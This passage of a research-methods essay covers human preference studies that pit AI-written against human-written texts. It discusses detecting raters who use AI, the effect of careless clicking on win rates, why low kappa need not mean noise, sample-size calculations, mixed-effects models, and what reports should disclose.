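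A 40-word rationale gives an AI detector much less text to judge than an article or the 450-word excerpts that Chakrabarty and colleagues screened with Pangram. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), Pangram marked all 456 comments from a Prolific study as human. That may be correct, but nobody knows how many AI comments Pangram would have caught.

When AI use is rare, many of the reasons flagged by even a good detector are human-written. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 reasons are AI-written, and that a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the human-written ones. It flags 80 of the 100 AI-written reasons and 18 of the 900 human-written ones, so about 18% of the flagged reasons (18 of 98) are human-written. The table shows how this share changes with the amount of AI use.

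| AI-written share of 1,000 reasons | AI reasons flagged | Human reasons flagged | Human share of flagged reasons | AI share of reasons not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 20 | 71% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 80 | 18 | 18% | 2.2% |
| 40% | 320 | 12 | 4% | 12% |

A person who reads the reasons and guesses would do much worse. If 10% of the reasons were written by AI, and Lebrun's 76% accuracy applied equally to human and AI text, about 74% of the reasons that person flagged would have been written by humans.

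Checking all of a rater's reasons together is safer than acting on a single flag. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of human-written reasons, an honest rater who writes 12 has about a 22% chance of at least one flag, but only about a 0.2% chance of three or more. These figures assume that the mistakes are independent, but a detector that wrongly flags someone's writing once because of its style will probably do so again.

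Researchers can measure a detector's error rates on their own task before relying on it. They can have volunteers write reasons for their ratings in a supervised room, have several models write reasons about the same texts, and count how many of each the detector flags. If it flags none of 200 human reasons, its true false-alarm rate is probably below 1.5%.

A flagged reason isn't enough to justify withholding payment or to show that the choice was dishonest. The researcher can keep the choice, leave the reason out of the analysis of why texts lost, and report the win rate with and without the flagged raters. Removing those raters may change the makeup of the sample. In a survey described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, men, college graduates and newer Prolific members were among those more likely to report using AI to help them write.

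### Typing and pasting records

Keystroke records are better evidence than the wording of a rater's reason, because they show whether the rater typed it. Zhang's typing check flagged every commercial agent that worked without human help and none of the people tested in person. *A Penny for Your Prompts* looked for people who copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten words from outside it, or who pasted something for every open question. This kind of rule suits a study that asks raters to quote the stories, since a phrase copied from a story into the answer box doesn't count as outside text.

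Records of raters' typing miss some AI use, and they can wrongly implicate someone who drafts answers in another program. They are also little evidence of how a rater chose between the two texts, because choosing takes one click. Participants in *A Penny for Your Prompts* knew that the study recorded their typing, and raters should know this too.

Blocking paste can backfire. When the same researchers tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of people gave useless or unrelated answers, and the researchers estimated that at least 27% may still have used AI. They recommend allowing paste and recording it, although a block might work better on a platform with more conscientious workers.

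No single check seems to be enough. The Pew Research Center reached that conclusion about fake survey respondents in general in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026). *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), an earlier version of Rilla's paper, describes a study in which a hidden instruction caught 16 people, but an automated bot check had given only two of them a low score. Adding checks also adds false alarms, which rose from 0% with one test to 2.4% with five among Zhang's in-person participants.

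### Identity checks, known panels and supervision

According to Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, the company verifies people's identities before they can enter studies and gives a credit of twice the cost of any submission that its bot checks flag. The credit doesn't cover an AI agent that those checks miss. An identity check also can't show that the verified person made the choice. Prolific has a separate detector for AI-assisted answers, but Sehgal and colleagues point out that it screens only open-ended ones.

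Approval ratings don't help much either. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal's data, about the same rate as for the other submissions. Where the instructions had clearly banned AI, they paid for all 60 submissions on which they had made a payment decision.

A known panel, meaning raters whom the researcher has checked and invites back, could reduce AI use, because a few workers account for most of it. Without the 21 heaviest users, the share of AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal's data falls from 1% to 0.4%. But heavy users are hard to identify in advance. Returning raters also gain experience that ordinary readers don't have, and may get better at spotting AI text.

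Supervision gives the strongest assurance that raters aren't using AI. Rilla and colleagues suggest live video sessions in which participants answer aloud, but note that these take labour and raise privacy concerns. Rating twelve pairs of 450-word excerpts and giving a short reason for each takes nearly an hour, so a supervisor watching eight raters at a time would need about 12 hours for 100 raters. Supervising everyone is practical for a small expert panel. A larger online study could supervise a random subgroup and use its typing records and reasons to calibrate the checks for AI use.

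### Do required reasons encourage AI use?

Requiring raters to give a reason can make them read more carefully, but it also gives them a writing task that a chatbot could do. The evidence that this tempts people to use AI is indirect. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* reports that AI use approaches one third in text-heavy crowd tasks. In Sehgal's data, AI help was more common in longer and better-paid studies. By contrast, the rate was lower in the longer version of *A Penny for Your Prompts*, but the groups were small. Its researchers still suspect that a long series of compulsory open questions would tempt even well-intentioned people.

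If asking for reasons does increase AI use, it could distort an experiment on whether explaining a preference changes it. Suppose AI models make 1% of the choices in the group that isn't asked for reasons and 9% in the group that is. If the human choices are evenly split and the models pick the AI text 85% of the time, the AI text's win rate will be 2.8 points higher in the second group, even if explaining a preference has no effect on it.

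Raters should be less tempted to use a chatbot if they are asked for reasons on only a few pairs, or if they are told that rough notes are fine and grammar doesn't matter. A bonus for detailed reasons may increase the temptation, since a chatbot can easily supply detail.

Researchers can also ask raters not to use AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected use on Prolific fell from 8% to zero after such a request, though the groups were too small for the difference to be significant. Rilla and colleagues cite an experiment in which up to 24% of workers used AI despite being asked not to.

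In a blinded study, a prominent warning about AI could make raters wonder whether a machine wrote one of the texts. It is safer to ask raters for their own opinion in their own words, without help from other people, websites or software. After the last pair, the researcher can ask directly whether they used AI, and promise that the answer won't affect their pay.

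## Analysing the ratings: noise, taste and sample size

When raters let a chatbot choose for them, the results can show a preference that the study's readers don't have, whereas random clicking can only hide a real preference. Researchers can't distinguish random clicking from honest differences in taste by looking only at how often raters agree.

### What random clicking does to a win rate

If a share c of raters choose at random and the rest choose the AI text at a rate W, then:

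observed win rate = (1 − c) × W + c / 2

If a share c of raters click at random, this multiplies the AI text's lead over 50% by (1 − c). With a true win rate of 70% and 20% careless raters, the measured win rate is 66%, so a lead of 20 points becomes 16. If attentive raters have no preference, the lead is zero however many people click at random. The formula also covers people who always click left, as long as the texts are placed at random, because those people then favour neither text.

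*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* reports an image-rating experiment that excluded Mechanical Turk workers whose answers showed a poor grasp of probability, leaving 29 of 60. The remaining workers' preferences were in the same direction as the full group's, but stronger.

A researcher who knows c can reverse the formula:

W = (observed win rate − c / 2) / (1 − c)

An observed 60% preference becomes 62.5% after correction if 20% of raters were careless, and 66.7% if 40% were. The correction doesn't make the result more significant, because it enlarges the margin of error by the same factor as the lead over 50%. Researchers rarely know c, the share of careless raters, and disagreement among raters may not be a reliable way to estimate it.

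### Why low agreement doesn't prove carelessness

Kappa can be zero when everyone reads carefully and the overall preference is clear. If every reader has a 62% chance of choosing the AI text in every pair, two readers make the same choice in:

0.62² + 0.38² = 52.9% of pairs

Kappa compares this agreement with the agreement expected by chance, which is calculated from the same overall shares and so is also 52.9%. Kappa is therefore 0, even though a 62% win rate over 1,000 independent judgments would be far above what chance would produce.

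The reason is that kappa depends on how much the AI text's chances change from one pair to the next. On average:

kappa = variance of the win rate between pairs / (W × (1 − W))

In the example, the AI text has the same chance of winning in each pair, so that chance has zero variance across pairs. Kappa also falls when results are lopsided, a problem that *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) notes even for AI judges.

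General readers in the famous-authors experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues had a kappa of only 0.12 for writing quality, yet they chose the AI excerpts 70% of the time once the researchers had trained the model on each author's books. By the formula above, the AI's win rate varied between pairs with a standard deviation of about 16 points, so readers leaned towards the AI text in most pairs, but by differing amounts.

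Carelessness also lowers kappa, so it could explain part of the gap between general readers and the experts, whose kappa was 0.67. It could explain the whole gap only if about 44% of the general readers chose at random. The other 56% would then have preferred the AI text about 86% of the time, compared with 58% for the experts. That is possible, but it seems more likely that general readers' tastes vary more or that they find the excerpts harder to tell apart.

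Low agreement does matter when a researcher wants to know which text is better in a particular pair. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k readers, where r is the reliability of one reader, is:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.1, three readers give a reliability of 0.25, and it takes 36 to reach 0.8. A study with three crowd readers per pair can estimate an overall win rate, but it can't reliably identify the pairs in which the AI text was better.

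### Telling noise from taste

Two different groups of readers can produce the same win rate and the same kappa. In one group, every reader chooses at random, with a 62% chance of picking the AI text. In the other, 62% of readers always choose the AI text and 38% always choose the human text. Both groups have a 62% win rate, 52.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.

McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) describe the general problem of treating a group's average as a description of its members. In their example, a crowd guessed the weight of an ox, and the average was right even though only one person's guess was.

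Showing the same pairs to the same people twice separates the two groups. The coin-tossers repeat their choice 52.9% of the time and the readers with fixed tastes repeat it every time. Real results will fall somewhere in between:

| The same rater, judging a pair twice | Different raters, judging the same pair | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Usually makes the same choice | Usually agree | One text is clearly better |
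| Usually makes the same choice | Often disagree | Raters have different tastes |
| Often changes | Often disagree | Raters are careless, or have no settled preference between these texts |

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of comparisons. They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had first called that answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". Raters could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been to a tie.

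The 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points, even before accounting for all the data coming from only ten people. This sample is too small to show that strong preferences last longer, though that is plausible. The researchers still relied on the difference when they tested their model, using only the "much better" choices.

A study of short stories, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), had more judgments but no repeated pairs. Seven English and psychology students read the same 60 pairs of AI stories, each about 500 words long. They chose the better story on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and then overall. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.07 across the six questions.

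The researchers attribute the disagreement to taste, partly because the students were internally consistent. For six of the seven students, choices on at least one quality matched their overall choices, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.83. But each student answered all six questions about a pair in one sitting, so someone who picked a story on a whim and then favoured it on every question would look just as consistent.

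The students' personal win rates are better evidence that tastes differed. One student preferred the story by the newer "reasoning" model in 80% of pairs, and another in 36.7%. A person choosing at random in 60 pairs would nearly always land between 37% and 63%, so at least the 80% reflects a real preference. The researchers also point to three pairs on which all seven students agreed, but chance alone would produce about one such pair. The study shows that some students had different tastes, but not how much of the remaining disagreement was noise.

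Evidence from other kinds of rating suggests that noise and taste both matter. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in texts and later labelled some of the texts again. They agreed with their own earlier labels (an average alpha of 0.44) more than with one another (0.32 to 0.33), as we would expect if their judgments differed. But 0.44 is still low, so much of the disagreement between people may have come from individuals labelling inconsistently. Some of the changes in their labels may have been improvements, since the raters were gaining experience.

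Raters were more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they scored how similar two AI answers were. When they saw a pair again with the order reversed, they gave exactly the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity. Similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than quality, and 24 repeats is a small sample.

### Correcting for inconsistent choices

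Political scientists have studied this problem with conjoint surveys, in which people choose between two profiles, such as candidates with different policies and backgrounds. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) replicated eight prominent studies and concluded that much of the variation in people's answers was effectively random noise. Even attentive people chose the same profile only about 75% of the time when they saw the same pair again moments later.

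The software package projoint estimates this inconsistency from one repeated task and corrects the results for it. The principle is simple if everyone has a fixed preference and is equally likely to slip each time. With R as the share of repeated choices that stay the same:

observed lead = true lead × √(2R − 1)

If R is 68%, the square root of 2R − 1 is 0.6, so an observed win rate of 60% implies a true one of 66.7%. If the inconsistency instead comes entirely from random clickers and everyone else is perfectly consistent, an R of 68% means that 64% of raters were clicking at random, and the same observed 60% implies a true win rate of 77.8%. The repeat rate alone isn't enough to determine which correction is right.

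Raters may also have no true preference to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a rater's inconsistency as a warning that the recorded preference may not be valid. A person choosing a book chooses once, even if undecided. The uncorrected win rate among attentive readers may predict such choices better than an estimate of what they would choose if they never wavered.

If each person rates 12 pairs, repeating three near the end would give a useful estimate of R for the whole group. With 100 raters, there would be 300 repeats and a margin of error of 5 or 6 points. Three repeats are too few to judge an individual rater. The win rate should use only the first judgment of each pair. People may remember an earlier choice and stick to it, so repeats within the same session probably overstate how stable preferences are. Waiting several days reduces this problem but loses the raters who don't come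 back.

### How many judgments a study needs

A study needs about 780 independent judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, using the usual 5% significance test:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection, 0.25 is the variance of an even two-way choice, and 0.05 is the lead over 50%. Halving the lead quadruples the number of judgments needed, because the formula divides by the square of the lead.

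Careless raters shrink the lead, so the study needs more judgments. If 20% of raters are careless, a lead of 5 points becomes 4, and the study needs 1 / 0.8², or about 1.56, times as many judgments.

Several judgments from one person also carry less information than the same number from different people. A reader who dislikes a model's style will probably reject it repeatedly. If each rater makes m judgments and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same rater, the required number rises by a factor of:

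1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. At that correlation, readers' personal win rates have a standard deviation of about 16 points when the average is 50%. A correlation of 0.1 is reasonable for planning because the typical differences between readers in the study of psychological depth imply a value slightly under 0.1.

| True win rate | Independent judgments | 20% careless raters | Ten judgments per rater | Both |
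|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 7,656 | 9,310 | 14,547 |
| 55% | 784 | 1,225 | 1,490 | 2,328 |
| 60% | 196 | 306 | 372 | 582 |
| 70% | 49 | 77 | 93 | 145 |

If 100 people each judge 12 pairs, the study has 1,200 judgments. But if judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 570 independent ones. The study could reliably detect a win rate of 56%, but not 55%. Spreading the same number of judgments across more raters would provide more information, although each new rater needs time to learn the task.

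Commercial evaluations have similar limits. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a language model, describes comparisons in which an average of 65 people judged 800 pairs of AI answers, or about 12 pairs each. If each pair got one judgment and the correlation between judgments by the same person was 0.1, the smallest win rate a comparison could reliably distinguish from 50% would be about 57%. The true correlation could be lower or higher.

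### How many texts a study needs

More raters can't make up for too few texts. The *New York Times* quiz drew more than 86,000 people, according to SmarterX, but it had only five pairs of passages. The average share of votes for the AI passages was 57.6% the day after publication. If the five pairs were a random sample of AI and human passages, that average would have a margin of error of about 12 points (roughly 46% to 69%) as an estimate for other passages. More readers would measure the preference between these ten passages more precisely, but would barely reduce that margin.

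The five pairs weren't a random sample either. FlowingData (2026) points out that they were short, isolated passages that didn't need to stay coherent for long, and suggests that longer texts would probably favour human writers for now. Adding more short passages couldn't test that.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* tested whether people can tell who wrote a text, collecting 14,789 decisions from 1,277 people on 678 texts, or about 22 decisions per text.

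The table shows the effect of spreading judgments over more texts. It assumes that win rates average near 50%, with a standard deviation of 16 points between pairs and another 16 points between raters.

| Pairs | Raters | Pairs judged by each rater | Total judgments | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86,000 | 5 | 430,000 | ±14 points |
| 5 | 240 | 5 | 1,200 | ±14 points |
| 12 | 100 | 12 | 1,200 | ±10 points |
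| 60 | 100 | 12 | 1,200 | ±6 points |
| 1,200 | 100 | 12 | 1,200 | ±4 points |

If each of 100 raters judges a different selection of 12 pairs from a pool of 60, the rating takes no longer than if everyone judges the same 12, and the estimate for AI writing in general is much more precise. However, the researcher must commission more human texts. Expanding the pool to 1,200 pairs adds little further precision, because differences between the raters then account for most of the error.

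*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) makes the general argument that the materials in an experiment are a sample, just as the participants are, and that researchers seldom take this into account. The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, which estimates an overall preference while allowing some pairs and some raters to favour the AI text more than others:

log-odds of choosing the AI text = overall preference + pair effect + rater effect

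The mixed-effects model estimates how much results vary between pairs and between raters, then widens the confidence interval to allow for other texts and other readers. In the study of psychological depth, students preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's 60% of the time in one comparison. When the researchers resampled the pairs but kept the same seven students, GPT-5 came out ahead in at least 99.9% of the resamples. The mixed-effects model, which also allowed for different students, gave a 95% interval from 43% to 78%.

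Of the 18 combinations of question and model comparison, ten were significant when the researchers allowed only for differences between pairs, and five when they used the mixed-effects model. As a group, the students therefore preferred GPT-5's stories fairly clearly, but seven students are weak evidence about readers in general.

These models can fail when there isn't enough data to estimate both kinds of variation. In six of the 18 combinations, the estimated variation between pairs was zero. Chakrabarty and colleagues had planned a model with reader and prompt effects, but it didn't reliably converge, so they used a method that allows for repeated judgments by the same reader but treats the excerpts as fixed.

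Their main result for the specially trained models doesn't seem to depend on this choice. The AI's win rate for quality ranged from 49% to 92% across the 30 authors. Treating the authors as the sample gives an average of 68%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. A simple calculation like this, with one win rate per text or author, is a useful check when a mixed-effects model fails.

The blog Data Colada argues that the number of texts a study needs depends on whether researchers want to generalise to other texts or to check that an effect has the cause they propose. An experiment on whether an AI label lowers ratings can compare ratings of the same story with and without the label, so a few carefully chosen stories may be enough to show an effect. A claim that readers prefer AI stories to human ones is about stories in general, so it has to be tested on many of them.

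### What a report should state

The same judgments can produce very different win rates, depending on how they are scored. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), people compared simulated judicial questions for realism. One model had 62 wins, 46 losses, 31 ties and 13 comparisons in a separate "bad" category. Its win rate was 40.8% if only outright wins counted, 51.0% if each tie counted as half a win, and 57.4% if the ties and "bad" comparisons were left out. The model could therefore seem worse than its rivals, equal to them or better, depending on a scoring rule that a report may not state.

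Agreement figures also depend on how researchers label the votes. If everyone sees a pair in the same order, researchers can record each vote as "left" or "right" instead of "AI" or "human". This changes the agreement expected by chance, even though the votes are the same. In the example of readers who choose the AI text 62% of the time, switching to "left" and "right" raises kappa from 0 to about 0.06 if the AI text is on the left in half the pairs. In the study of psychological depth, the average alpha fell from 0.070 to 0.048 when the researchers recorded votes by model instead of position.

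Readers of a study also need to know how the researchers decided when to stop collecting data. Chakrabarty and colleagues disclosed that they planned to recruit 120 general readers and recruited 516. A larger sample is usually better, but researchers who keep adding raters until a result becomes significant will often find a preference that doesn't exist.

To let others judge the result, a report should give:

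- The source of the texts, including the models, the prompts, the lengths and how the researchers chose among several outputs.
- The number of pairs, raters and judgments, with the number of judgments per pair and per rater.
- Who the raters were, how the researchers recruited and paid them, and what they knew about the source of the texts.
- The exact question, whether raters could declare a tie, and how the researchers assigned texts to the left and right.
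- The win rate as a percentage, the rule for counting ties, and a confidence interval that allows for differences between both raters and texts.
- The win rate before and after exclusions, with the exclusion rule and the number of people it removed.
- Raw agreement as well as kappa or alpha, how the researchers recorded the votes, and the results of any repeated pairs.
- The planned sample size and analysis, and any changes to them.

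Averages can hide differences between raters and between texts, so a report should also show how win rates vary across raters and pairs. Publishing the texts and the anonymous individual judgments is even better, because other researchers can then check whether a different tie rule or exclusion rule changes the result.
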